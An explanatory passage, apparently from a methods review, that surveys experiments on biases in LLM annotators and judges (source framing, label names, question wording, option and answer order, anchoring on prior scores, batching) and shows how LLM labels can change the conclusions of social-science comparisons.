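Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, varied the source on a much larger scale. Four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) each wrote 50 statements on each of 24 contested topics, 4,800 in total. All four then rated their agreement with every statement under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no source, and the others attributed the statement to a person, a person from a named country, or an LLM.

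When the prompt named no source, average agreement was above 90% for every pair of models. Agreement fell for all four models when the prompt attributed the same statements to "a person from China". DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, showed the largest drop, 6.2% over all topics and 24.4% on international relations. On international relations, the drop was 14.2% for Grok 2 and 2.6% for o3-mini, while Mistral's 4.5% drop was not statistically significant.

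DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement with a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence was 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China", on the grounds that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. The model was apparently rating how well the statement fitted its supposed author. The direction of the effect also depends on the topic, since DeepSeek's agreement with statements about the war in Gaza rose slightly when they were attributed to a person from China. These ratings measure agreement with opinions and don't come from a codebook, so the size of the effects may not carry over to ordinary labelling.

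Attribution also affects judges that compare two answers. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), judges most preferred answers attributed to an expert, followed by those attributed to a human, an LLM and an unknown author. Swapping the labels "expert" and "unknown" between two answers changed how often the judges chose the first one by 18 points, and swapping "human" and "unknown" changed it by 7. The judges almost never mentioned the labels in their explanations.

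A judge may also be told that it wrote the answer itself, for example when a developer has a model score and revise its own drafts. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. To keep writing style out of the comparison, they had each model pick 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then scored these selections from 1 to 7 on four criteria. The researchers paired each judge's own selections with other models' selections that the judge had scored almost equally when it saw no label. They then showed the judge each selection twice, once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model".

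The same selection scored 0.43 points higher on average when it was labelled as the judge's own than when it was labelled as another model's, and true and false labels had the same effect. All ten judges showed this difference. Compared with their scores without labels, six judges raised the scores of work labelled as their own and lowered those of work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores for work labelled as its own (by 0.28), and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for work labelled as another model's (by 0.34). Chae and colleagues found that the models did not generally favour their own selections when they saw no label. This analysis adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

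When they repeated the test on research proposals, the own-work label raised overall scores by 0.20 on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. Shifts this small matter mostly when two answers are close. The direction also varies between studies. In the ratings by Germani and Spitale, three of the four models agreed less with statements when told they had written them, though those models were older and the task was different.

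### When a label's name overrides its definition

Category names are part of the framing too. A political scientist may define "protest" more narrowly than everyday English does, and *Codebook LLMs* (2024) warns that an LLM may ignore the definition and label by the everyday meaning. Ordinary accuracy checks can't detect this, because the two meanings lead to the same label on most texts.

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, made label names conflict with their definitions by shuffling the definitions so that none stayed with its original label. For example, the definition of a march might appear under the name "rally". Given a text about a march, a model would then answer "rally" if it followed the supplied definition and "march" if it followed the familiar meaning. The table shows how often Mistral 7B did each, as a percentage of 1,000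 documents, averaged over ten shuffles.

| Texts | Followed the definition | Kept the original label | Gave another label | Gave no valid label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protest events | 10.8 | 55.8 | 32.4 | 1.1 |
| Political violence in Pakistan | 12.9 | 20.9 | 65.3 | 0.9 |
| Party manifestos | 3.2 | 30.3 | 57.9 | 8.6 |

The model's answers matched the original labels more often than the supplied definitions on all three sets, but on two of them most answers matched neither, so the shuffling mainly disrupted the model's labeling. Llama 3.3 70B did better in a smaller test of 200 documents per set and one shuffle. It followed the definitions 24.5% of the time on both the protest and violence sets, but never on the manifestos, and it still kept the original label at least about twice as often.

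Mishra and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, training them further on human labels for each of the three sets, and repeated the test. The models kept the original label more often in all six cases, by 4.6 to 29.4 points. They followed the definitions less often on protest events, showed no clear change in three cases, and improved only once, when Llama gained 2.0 points on manifestos. Accuracy with the original codebook rose in all six cases, so all six models would have passed a standard check, but they would have been harder to redirect if a team later revised its definitions.

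Worked examples in the prompt had much more influence. When the researchers shuffled the definitions but left the old labels on the examples, Mistral's average F1 score under the new scheme was about 0.02. When they relabelled the examples to match the new definitions, the score rose to between 0.49 and 0.70. Changing a codebook's definitions without changing its examples may therefore have almost no effect.

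Keeping the original label may not be a mistake, since a person who found a march defined under "rally" would suspect a misprint. Mishra and colleagues offer the shuffled codebooks as a diagnostic, and no researcher would want to annotate with one. Neutral names avoid the contradiction between name and definition. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tests names such as LABEL_1 on reports of political events, but it leaves the original names in the instructions and in some definitions, and it acknowledges that the results do not isolate the effect of familiar names.

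Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, used more realistic changes. They gave 13 judges a safety policy and then two variants of it. One variant made every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe. The other was stricter and made any mention of a listed subject unsafe, even a request for neutral information. On requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the judges changed an average of 5% of their verdicts, but following the variants would have required changing more than 15%. Leaving the original policy out of the prompt made almost no difference to accuracy, which suggests that the judges were applying a standard they had learned in training.

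They then asked the judges to sort the same requests into class 1 and class 2, with the same definitions and no mention of safety. This more than doubled the number of verdicts that changed with the policy, so the judges had understood the definitions well enough to apply them, at least in part. The increase can't be attributed to the label names alone, because the test removed every other reference to safety as well as the words "safe" and "unsafe".

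As a control, Alloula and colleagues also wrote a policy under which only ball sports were unsafe. Most judges applied it perfectly. However, the Claude models and one other general model mislabelled 15% to 45% of the requests that were harmful in the ordinary sense but unrelated to sport. The errors therefore go in one direction, and a platform that adopts the stricter policy will keep getting too few unsafe labels, because the judges tend to label borderline texts by the usual meaning of "unsafe".

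### Asking whether a text is toxic or non-toxic

A yes/no question names only one category. An annotator that answers consistently should say "yes" to exactly one of "Is this text toxic?" and "Is this text non-toxic?". In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 judges such pairs of questions about toxicity, truthfulness, grammar, and whether an answer gives real help with a prohibited goal.

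Every judge gave some contradictory answers. GPT-5 did so on 2.1% of the texts about toxicity and 10.7% of those about prohibited goals. The rates for Llama 3.1 8B were 7.4% and 41.1%, and two models with fewer than 4 billion parameters gave contradictory answers on more than half of all items. Some of the contradictions in the best models may come from variation between identical runs, which Hwang and colleagues did not subtract.

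The Llama models leaned towards "yes" and the OpenAI models towards "no". A judge that leans towards "no" labels fewer texts toxic when asked whether they are toxic, and more when asked whether they are non-toxic. The OpenAI models' lean was at most 1.4 points, so the choice of question would change their totals only slightly.

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found much larger shifts between yes/no questions and a neutral question that names both categories. For a contract clause, the neutral question is whether it is valid or void, and the yes/no question is only whether it is valid. On 3,394 English items from legal texts, GPT-4o chose the second category (the "no" answer) 37% of the time with the neutral question and 63% with the yes/no question. The four other models also chose it more often with the yes/no question. The extra "no" answers were often correct,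 so accuracy sometimes improved.

In Braun's experiment, the answers moved towards the second category, whether "yes" or "no" expressed it. This explanation fits the counts better than Braun's conclusion that LLMs are biased towards the word "no", whatever it means in context. When Braun asked whether the model disagreed that the first category applied, "yes" stood for the second category. All five models answered "yes" more than half the time, and chose the second category more often than with the neutral question. In German and Polish there was no common direction, and Braun tested only one wording of each kind of question.

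### Evidence from questions that are not labelling tasks

Other experiments vary positive and negative wording when models answer questions for themselves, with no text to classify and no codebook. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas, with a proposal that someone should, or should not, take a particular action. Disagreeing with "should not" counted as endorsing the action. By this measure, four small models endorsed the action 24% of the time with "should" and 77% with "should not". The measure overstates endorsement, because a person can reject a ban without recommending the action. People who read a sample of the answers found that it overcounted real endorsement by 38%, so the instability was smaller than it first appeared, but it remained.

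In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) asked eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters questions about people from different social groups, using passages that didn't contain the answer. The benchmark's bias score, which measures stereotyped answers, was about twice as high when the question was negative. Both studies show that small models handle positive and negative wording inconsistently, but neither measures the error rate of an annotator given a text and a definition.

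Elkins and Chun tried using an LLM judge instead of people to sort the answers into five categories, including abstention. The judge labelled abstentions as agreement or disagreement, the opposite of the drift towards "none" in Kotte's abortion tweets.

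## Experiments on the order of options and on earlier labels shown to the model

A labelling prompt has to list its options in some order, and in many systems it also includes earlier results, such as the score a previous draft received. Researchers have separately measured the effects of the order of labels in a list, the order of two answers being compared, and an earlier score or label. In one careful test, the newest LLM judges showed almost no preference for an answer based on its position. Label order and earlier scores or labels still affect many models.

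### The order of the labels

Many codebooks use ranked labels, such as five steps from very negative to very positive. Assigning these labels to texts is called ordinal classification, and prompts for it usually number the labels. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 200 sentences from film reviews, with 25 worked examples in the prompt. In one version of the prompt, 1 meant very negative and 5 meant very positive. The other version reversed the list, so that 1 meant very positive, and renumbered the worked examples to match. The researchers then translated the numbers back into words and counted the sentences whose label differed between the two versions.

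At temperature zero, the share of labels that changed after the reversal ranged from 8.5% (GPT-5.4) to 19.5% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick). Wang and colleagues attribute all of these changes to the order because they treat output at temperature zero as deterministic. Yorke's reruns of GPT-4.1 make that assumption doubtful. A second round at temperature 0.7 is more informative because each model also labelled the sentences twice with an identical prompt. The table shows the percentage of labels that changed.

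| Model | Same prompt again | Labels reversed | Difference | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 6.0 | 18.5 | 12.5 | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6.0 | 18.5 | 12.5 | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.0 | 16.5 | 11.5 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 10.5 | 10.5 | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.5 | 13.0 | 8.5 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16.0 | 21.0 | 5.0 | No |
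| Qwen3.7-Plus | 13.5 | 15.5 | 2.0 | No |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.5 | 9.5 | 2.0 | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13.0 | 14.5 | 1.5 | No |

Wang and colleagues argue that the last four models are also biased and that noise hides the bias. They may be right, but 200 sentences are too few to distinguish a small effect from none.

The reversal changes what each number means as well as the order of the options. People usually give high numbers to good things, and a model that has learned this convention will sometimes write 5 for a glowing review even when the prompt defines 5 as very negative. Some of the further tests, on the small model Qwen3-8B, point to this explanation. The share of labels that changed rose by 48.8 points when the description of the labels was removed and only the worked examples showed what each number meant. It rose by 59.5 points when words replaced the numbers. An increase that large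 is hard to explain by list order alone, but it would make sense if the reversal attached each word to the opposite meaning, much as Mishra and colleagues did when they shuffled definitions.

The share of labels that changed was 16.3 points lower with three categories than with five, and 17.3 points lower with two. The two-category tasks were hate speech and offensive language, so a hateful/not hateful label is probably less affected than a five-point severity scale.

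Rearranging the worked examples often changed more labels than reversing the list of labels did. Reordering the same 25 examples changed between 10.0% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 33.0% (Llama 4 Maverick) of labels. Moving some or all of them after the sentence being labeled changed between 13.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 61.5% (Claude Sonnet 4.5), and Claude's accuracy fell by 26 points when all the examples came last. These figures overstate the difference from the label-order test because a sentence counted as changed if any of several arrangements altered its label. They also come from the round that had no rerun for comparison.

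An older experiment found that the order of options hardly affected accuracy. In *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024) had Claude 3 Sonnet sort 2,000 short texts into six emotions and listed the emotions in five different orders. Accuracy averaged 54.2% and varied by about 0.4 points. This is a cleaner test of order because "anger" means the same thing wherever it appears in the list. But the experiment measured accuracy and calibration, not how many labels changed.

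In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), reordering the items in the scoring rubric changed the top-ranked answer on 15% to 41% of prompts. GPT-OSS-120B, the judge with the weakest average position bias, still changed its top choice on 21% to 38% of prompts. Rankings can change even when scores rise as often as they fall, because a small change can reverse the order of two answers with nearly equal scores.

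### Swapping two answers

The swap test is the standard check for judges that compare answers. The judge picks the better of two answers, then picks again with their order reversed. A judge that goes by content picks the same answer both times. If it picks the same position both times, whether first or second, its verdict has changed with the order.

In 2023, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google showed pairs of Reddit post summaries in both orders to three sizes of PaLM 2, the model they were using to produce AI preference labels (*RLAIF vs. RLHF*, 2024). The largest model picked the same position both times in 18% of pairs, the middle one in 21% and the smallest in 56%. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the smallest model was less consistent than chance.

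The smallest model was not guessing, because when it picked the same position in both orders, it picked the second 99% of the time. The middle model also leaned towards the second answer (91%), but the largest leaned towards the first (94%). Any correction that assumes all judges favour the first answer would therefore make some of them worse. Lee and colleagues instead averaged the judge's probabilities over both orders before training on them.

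The 18% is probably an underestimate of how often order matters in practice, because for this task the researchers kept only pairs in which a human rater had strongly preferred one summary. Labels on close pairs are more likely to flip when the order changes.

Some studies report the lean instead of the number of changed verdicts. Let $f$ be the share of pairs in which the judge picks the first position both times, and $s$ the share in which it picks the second both times. In the remaining pairs it picks each position once. If there are no ties, the first position wins this share of all verdicts:

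$$P(\text{first}) = f + \frac{1-f-s}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{f-s}{2}$$

The distance from one half is then $|f-s|/2$. For the largest PaLM 2 model, $f$ is about 17% and $s$ is about 1%, so the distance is 0.08. For the smallest model, it is 0.27. The distance is zero whenever a judge's changed verdicts split evenly between the two positions, even if many verdicts change.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) applies this measure to 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers. Scores ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. Cheap models did worst, even within one family. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.125, much higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers had predicted that three reasoning models would all score below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did (0.038). GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.05 or more, which means that, if there were no ties, each chose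 the answer in one position at least 10 more times per 100 pairs than the answer in the other.

### Position bias beyond chance

Neither measure shows how many verdicts would have changed without a swap. To estimate this, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, sent each original prompt twice. They subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on the repeat from the share that changed after the swap, and called the result the excess. The excess can understate the effect of the swap, because a random change sometimes cancels one the swap caused, but it should not overstate it.

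The correction matters most for inconsistent judges. Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 15% of its verdicts after the swap, which looks close to PaLM 2's 18%. But it also changed about 9% when nothing had moved, leaving an excess of 6 per 100. (Lee and colleagues did not rerun their prompts, but the strong lean towards one position suggests that chance explains little of their 18%.)

The position test covered 439 questions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer from public training datasets. Two of the seven LLM judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, were also judges in the older benchmark that the study extends. The other five date from 2026. The table shows the excess per 100 verdicts for the swap and three other changes. The last row shows the range for eight typed decision models, a cheaper kind of judge.

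| Judge | Answers swapped | Emotional tone | Citation on the better answer | Majority said to prefer the worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 37 | 17 | 7 | 15 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 21 | 30 | 14 | 3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 | 38 | 29 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3 | 29 | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 31 | 35 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6 | 35 | 29 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6 | 35 | 26 | 3 |
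| Eight typed decision models | 8–24 | 24–39 | 8–38 | 3–27 |

Position bias has nearly disappeared in the five 2026 judges. Four of them still show a statistically significant effect, but none of these effects is clearly above 5 verdicts per 100, the smallest that Lukassen and colleagues count as a bias. They instructed every judge to ignore the order of the answers, but this cannot fully explain the decline, because the two 2024 judges received the same instruction.

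Not every recent model does this well. *BayesJudge* (2026) ran swap tests on summaries of news articles. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave inconsistent verdicts on 908 pairs. In 794 of them it chose whichever summary came second both times, and in one it chose whichever came first. DeepSeek V4 Flash was inconsistent on 142 pairs and had a much weaker lean (68 for the second position, 38 for the first). Lukassen and colleagues used a different task and prompt, so the difference between Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 5.5 can't be attributed to the change of model alone. It is still a good reason to run the swap test on the model and task at hand before relying on a result from elsewhere.

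### Tone and citations

The 2026 judges still react strongly to how an answer is written, and they penalise emotional language. For the tone test, GPT-4 Turbo rewrote answers to maths and science questions in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful voice. Both answers in each pair were correct, but one explained the result more clearly. When the clearer answer was rewritten emotionally, the typical 2026 judge's accuracy fell from 97% to 30%. Accuracy hardly changed when the less clear answer was rewritten, because the penalty then fell on the worse answer.

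In the citation test, GPT-4 Turbo added an invented book, web address or quotation to one answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured answers with these citations, but every later judge in the study favoured answers without them. The typical 2026 judge's accuracy rose from 67% to 89% when the worse answer had the citation, and fell to 31% when the better answer had it. The citation swayed the verdict in both cases, so the rise doesn't indicate better judgment.

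These reactions are less clearly errors than the position effects are. Swapping the order of two answers changes neither answer, but an angry explanation of an arithmetic problem may be a worse answer, and the rewriting may also have made it less clear. Some of the citations are absurd. One supports an answer about the life cycle of birds with a remark about a bird leaving its nest, attributed to Nelson Mandela, and it is sensible to distrust that answer. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. A fair test would need real citations and human verdicts on the rewritten answers.

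Even so, newer judges are not steadier in every respect. Averaged over all twelve tests in the study, the excess was 8.7 per 100 for GPT-4o and 9.7 for the typical 2026 judge.

### Judges that return only probabilities

A typed decision model receives a text and a question with a fixed set of options, and returns a probability for each option without writing anything, while an LLM judge usually writes a short explanation before its verdict. Developers made most typed models by further training ordinary LLMs to return these probabilities. Perplexity Decider, for example, is built on Qwen3.8-27B, one of the five LLM judges from 2026.

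The typical typed model costs about 4 US cents per 1,000 verdicts, compared with about $1.50 for a typical 2026 LLM judge, and takes a sixth of the time. Most of the difference arises because the LLM judges are prompted to write an explanation of 90 to 540 tokens. An LLM that gave only its verdict would cost less, but its biases might also change.

All eight typed models show position bias, with an excess ranging from 8 per 100 for Jev and Perplexity Decider to 24 for the small model Tev1. Five lean towards the second answer and three towards the first. All eight show more position bias than any 2026 LLM judge. Perplexity Decider and Clef are both based on Qwen3.8-27B, and their position excess is 8 and 14 respectively, against 6 for Qwen itself. The gap is much wider when the prompt claims that most people prefer the worse answer, with an excess of 26 and 27, against 6 for Qwen. Something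 in the conversion from Qwen to a typed model therefore adds bias, but Lukassen and colleagues cannot tell whether it is the extra training, the form of the request or the missing explanation.

Six of the eight typed models gave the same verdict more than 99.7% of the time when they received the same prompt again. A developer who checked only repeatability could miss position bias, because a judge that always favours the second answer also gives the same verdict every time.

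The probabilities help to find doubtful verdicts. Across most of the tests, 30% of verdicts changed when the typed model had given its choice a probability below 0.6, but only 3% changed when the probability was above 0.9. The exceptions were tone and citations on the better answer, which overturned confident verdicts as well. On roughly a fifth of the pairs, a swap moved the typical typed model's probability by more than 0.10 without changing its verdict. Using the probability as a training score would pass that shift on to the trained model, even though the verdicts look stable.

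### An earlier score in the prompt

Tversky and Kahneman also ran the best-known experiment on anchoring. People who had just seen a wheel of fortune stop at 10 estimated the share of African countries in the United Nations at 25%, while those who saw it stop at 65 estimated 45%. LLM judges often see earlier scores, which could act as anchors. In many systems, a model writes a draft, a judge scores it, and the model revises it if the score is too low. The old score can still be in the prompt when the judge reads the new version.

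Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, built a test around this workflow. They took 20 tasks in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions, with one fixed answer of middling to good quality for each. Eight judges scored the answers from 0 to 5, where 4 or more counts as accepted, under three conditions:

- The judge saw only the task, the answer and the scoring rubric.
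- The prompt also mentioned that the answer was a revision.
- The prompt mentioned the revision and added an attempt number and a prior score, drawn at random between 0 and 3.99.

The answers were identical in all three conditions, so the scores should have been too. The table shows how scores in the third condition differed from those in the first. There were about 185,000 valid responses across all conditions.

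| Judge | Change in mean score | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The two strongest effects were in commercial models that many developers would have chosen as judges. The two larger Llama models hardly reacted, and neither model's change in acceptance was distinguishable from zero. Size doesn't explain this, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama reacted least and the 3-billion one reacted about as much as DeepSeek-R1. Scores also fell less for code review, by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 for the other three types of task. With only five answers per type, though, these averages could differ on another set of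 tasks.

If the prior score acts as an anchor, like the number in the wheel-of-fortune experiment, a prior score of 1.0 should pull the new score down further than a prior score of 3.9. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1's average fell from 5.00 to 4.36 when the prompt contained a prior score, but the value of that score made almost no difference. On a summarisation task, however, each extra point in the prior score raised the new score by about 0.27. At least part of the effect therefore seems to come from being told that an earlier attempt had failed, whatever its score. The experiment cannot isolate the effect of the prior score's value, because all the prior scores were below the pass mark and the third condition also added the attempt number. Testing high prior scores, or an irrelevant number in the same place, would help to separate the effect of the value from the effect of the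 reported failure.

These judges were not told that the scores were random, so some change in their ratings may be reasonable. But a developer who reruns a judge on a revised draft wants a judgment that doesn't depend on the earlier result. If Claude 4.5 Sonnet rejects acceptable revisions because earlier drafts failed, the developer pays for extra rounds of revision and the system discards good answers.

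### An earlier wrong label

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested labels instead of scores, on 441 messages from a commercial system that checks marketing campaigns for compliance. People had labelled each message compliant, drifting or prohibited. An earlier classifier, Llama 3 8B, had labelled only about half of them correctly.

GPT-4.1 first relabelled the 222 messages that the classifier had got wrong. It corrected 21.6% of them without seeing the old label. Mentioning a revision made little difference (23.0%), but GPT-4.1 corrected only 11.3% when the prompt included the wrong label. Even without seeing the old label, it was a poor check on the classifier, because it gave 65.8% of the messages the same wrong label. That figure rose to 81.5% when the prompt included the label.

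The classifier had labelled the other 219 messages correctly, and the researchers made up a wrong earlier label for each. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%, and it gave the made-up label to 17 (10.2%) of the 167 messages it had labelled correctly without an anchor.

In both tests, all the earlier labels shown to GPT-4.1 were wrong. The results show that it follows wrong labels too readily, but they don't show that hiding all earlier labels would make a whole pipeline more accurate, since many of those labels would be right.

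Two remedies had mixed results. On one summarisation task, GPT-4.1's score fell by 0.43 points when it saw the earlier attempt and score. The fall was 0.63 when the prompt also told it to reason through each criterion first, and 0.46 when the prompt warned it to disregard prior scores and revision data. With the warning, the size of the earlier score no longer affected the new one, but the overall drop remained. This is partly because both instructions also raised the score GPT-4.1 gave when it saw no earlier attempt or score, from 4.25 to about 4.5, which left more room for a drop.

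On the compliance messages, the warning worked better. With it, accuracy on the second group was 74.4% whether or not a made-up label was present, and 7 of 163 correct labels changed to the made-up one, compared with 17 of 167 without the warning. But the warning did not fully restore GPT-4.1's ability to correct old mistakes. The model corrected 29.7% of the first group without the old label and 22.5% with it. With reasoning, the drop was larger, from 36.9% to 22.5%. Leaving irrelevant scores and labels out of the prompt is simpler and doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

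### Several texts in one prompt

When an LLM labels many texts in one prompt, its earlier labels become part of the input for each later one. Researchers batch texts this way to save money, because they send the instructions only once per batch. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with batches of 1 to 1,000 tweets, using 3,962 tweets from the collection that Gilardi and colleagues had used.

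Six of the eight models lost less than 2 points of accuracy when they labeled tweets in batches of 100 instead of one at a time, and the cost fell by more than 80%. Claude Haiku 4.5 never lost more than 1.1 points, even with 1,000 tweets at once. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano lost 27 to 36 points in batches of 250 or more, partly because software could no longer read their output. In very large batches, most models became 5 to 9 points less accurate at judging whether a tweet was relevant, but several became more accurate at sorting tweets by topic. Pipal and colleagues suggest that seeing many tweets together helps a model place the boundaries between topics.

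If they are right, the neighbouring tweets improved the labels in this case. The experiment can't show how often one label influences the next, because the researchers shuffled the tweets once and kept that order throughout. Putting each tweet into several different batches and comparing its labels would show this. For now, stable accuracy is good evidence that moderate batches don't harm overall quality, but weak evidence that each label is independent of its neighbours. Dependence between labels matters if the tweets arrive sorted, say by date or political party, because errors could then cluster within one group.

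Asking several questions about each tweet in one prompt also lowered accuracy slightly. With up to ten questions, accuracy stayed within 2.2 points of the single-question result for every model except GPT-5-nano. With 25 questions, it fell by 1.6 to 6.1 points for the same seven models. A control prompt of the same length, with background reading in place of the extra questions, did not cause this drop, so the drop was due to the number of questions rather than the length of the prompt.

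## Published studies repeated with LLM and human annotators

Social scientists usually label texts to compare groups. They may ask whether one party's manifestos are more right-wing than another's, or whether pupils write better essays after a new course. Several teams have repeated published comparisons with LLM labels instead of human ones. The conclusion often changes, even when the LLM is accurate by the usual measures. But people also disagree about many of the texts, so a changed conclusion doesn't always mean the LLM was wrong.

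### A false difference between two groups

Suppose a forum has a sport section and a politics section with 5,000 posts each, and 10% of the posts in each section are hateful. An LLM annotator misses 10% of the hateful posts in both sections. It wrongly labels 2% of the other posts in sport as hateful, and 6% in politics, where more people quote insults to object to them.

| | Sport | Politics |
|---|---|---|
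| Hateful posts | 500 | 500 |
| Hateful posts flagged | 450 | 450 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 90 | 270 |
| **All posts flagged** | **540** | **720** |
| Measured rate | 10.8% | 14.4% |

The measured gap is 3.6 points. Its standard error, which indicates how far the gap would typically vary by chance, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.108 \times 0.892}{5000} + \frac{0.144 \times 0.856}{5000}} \approx 0.0066$$

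or 0.66 points. The gap is therefore about 5.4 standard errors, and researchers usually accept a difference as real at about 2. They would report with great confidence that the politics section is more hateful, which is false. An accuracy check would not warn them, because the labels match the reference labels on 95.4% of the posts.

More data makes this worse, because the same gap then spans more standard errors. It would be only 1.7 standard errors with 500 posts per section, which most researchers would attribute to chance, but 17 standard errors with 50,000 posts per section.

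Errors that are equally common in both groups do a different kind of damage. If the false benign rate $b$ and the false alarm rate $a$ are the same in both, and the true rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, then

$$\text{measured gap} = (p_2 - p_1)(1 - a - b)$$

For any annotator that does better than guessing, the second bracket lies between 0 and 1, so equal error rates shrink a real difference but cannot create one. In the forum example, the true rates are equal and the whole gap comes from false alarms. Harmless posts make up 90% of the total, and their false alarm rate is 4 percentage points higher in politics, which produces a gap of 3.6 percentage points.

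Errors that average out to zero can still bias a comparison between groups. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a case where an LLM scores one group too high by $\delta/2$ and an equally large group too low by $\delta/2$. The overall average is correct, but the estimated difference between the groups is off by $\delta$. Such unequal errors are plausible in practice. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that an LLM may do worse on particular topics, linguistic styles or demographic groups, which are often what social scientists want to compare.

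### Two studies and eight LLMs

A more accurate annotator can give a worse estimate. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated 10,000 patients who received either a new antibiotic or an older drug, with annotators who read the medical notes for adverse reactions. The new drug's true effect was 1.0 in log-odds, the scale that logistic regression uses.

| Simulated annotator | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
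|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of reactions to the new drug, 1% to the old | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of reactions to the new drug, 30% to the old | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator came closest to the truth, but only by a small margin. Yang and Wang made up these error rates, so the simulation shows that this can happen but not how often.

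They then repeated two real studies with eight LLMs. One was a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 young pupils in 30 American schools. Trained raters had scored the pupils' essays, and their scores gave an effect of 0.44 on writing about social studies. The scores from all eight LLMs also gave a positive effect, but a smaller one, between 0.19 and 0.35. Closer agreement with the human scores did not reliably bring the estimate closer to the original. GPT-OSS-120B's scores had the highest correlation with the human scores (0.73) but gave a fairly low effect, while Gemma 3 27B's scores, with a correlation of 0.65, gave the effect closest to the original.

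The other study tested whether Russian state television links officials to good economic news more than to bad. Crowd workers' labels had shown that it does, by about 24 percentage points. Some LLMs reproduced this result, but Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5 72B gave estimates with the opposite sign. Pairs of annotators disagreed on 29% to 66% of the news fragments. Gemma and GPT-OSS-120B, whose estimate was positive, disagreed on half of them. Two annotators choosing yes or no by coin toss would disagree as often, so the models were probably interpreting what it means to attribute news to an official differently. The literacy trial's detailed scoring rubric left less room for such differences in interpretation.

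### 2,361 hypotheses

To measure how often conclusions change when LLMs replace human annotators, Baumann and colleagues collected 37 annotation tasks from 21 published datasets, including party manifestos, tweets, news articles and survey answers. They had 18 LLMs label the texts with five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They then split each dataset into two groups, for example by party, by the author's sex or by whether the text contained a certain word, and tested whether the share of a label differed between the groups. They tested each of the resulting 2,361 hypotheses with the human labels and again with the LLM labels, and counted the LLM's conclusion as wrong if it differed from the human one.

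The table shows how often this happened. False positives are given as a percentage of the hypotheses for which human labels showed no significant difference, and missed and reversed differences as percentages of those for which human labels showed one. The overall risk gives the two groups of hypotheses equal weight, so it is half the sum of the other three columns.

| Source of labels | False positives | Missed differences | Reversed differences | Overall risk |
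|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3 | 31.7 | 4.3 | 31.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7 | 32.4 | 5.0 | 31.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.3 | 37.0 | 6.9 | 36.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8 | 59.1 | 15.7 | 50.3 |
| Random labels | 8.0 | 93.0 | 4.3 | 52.6 |

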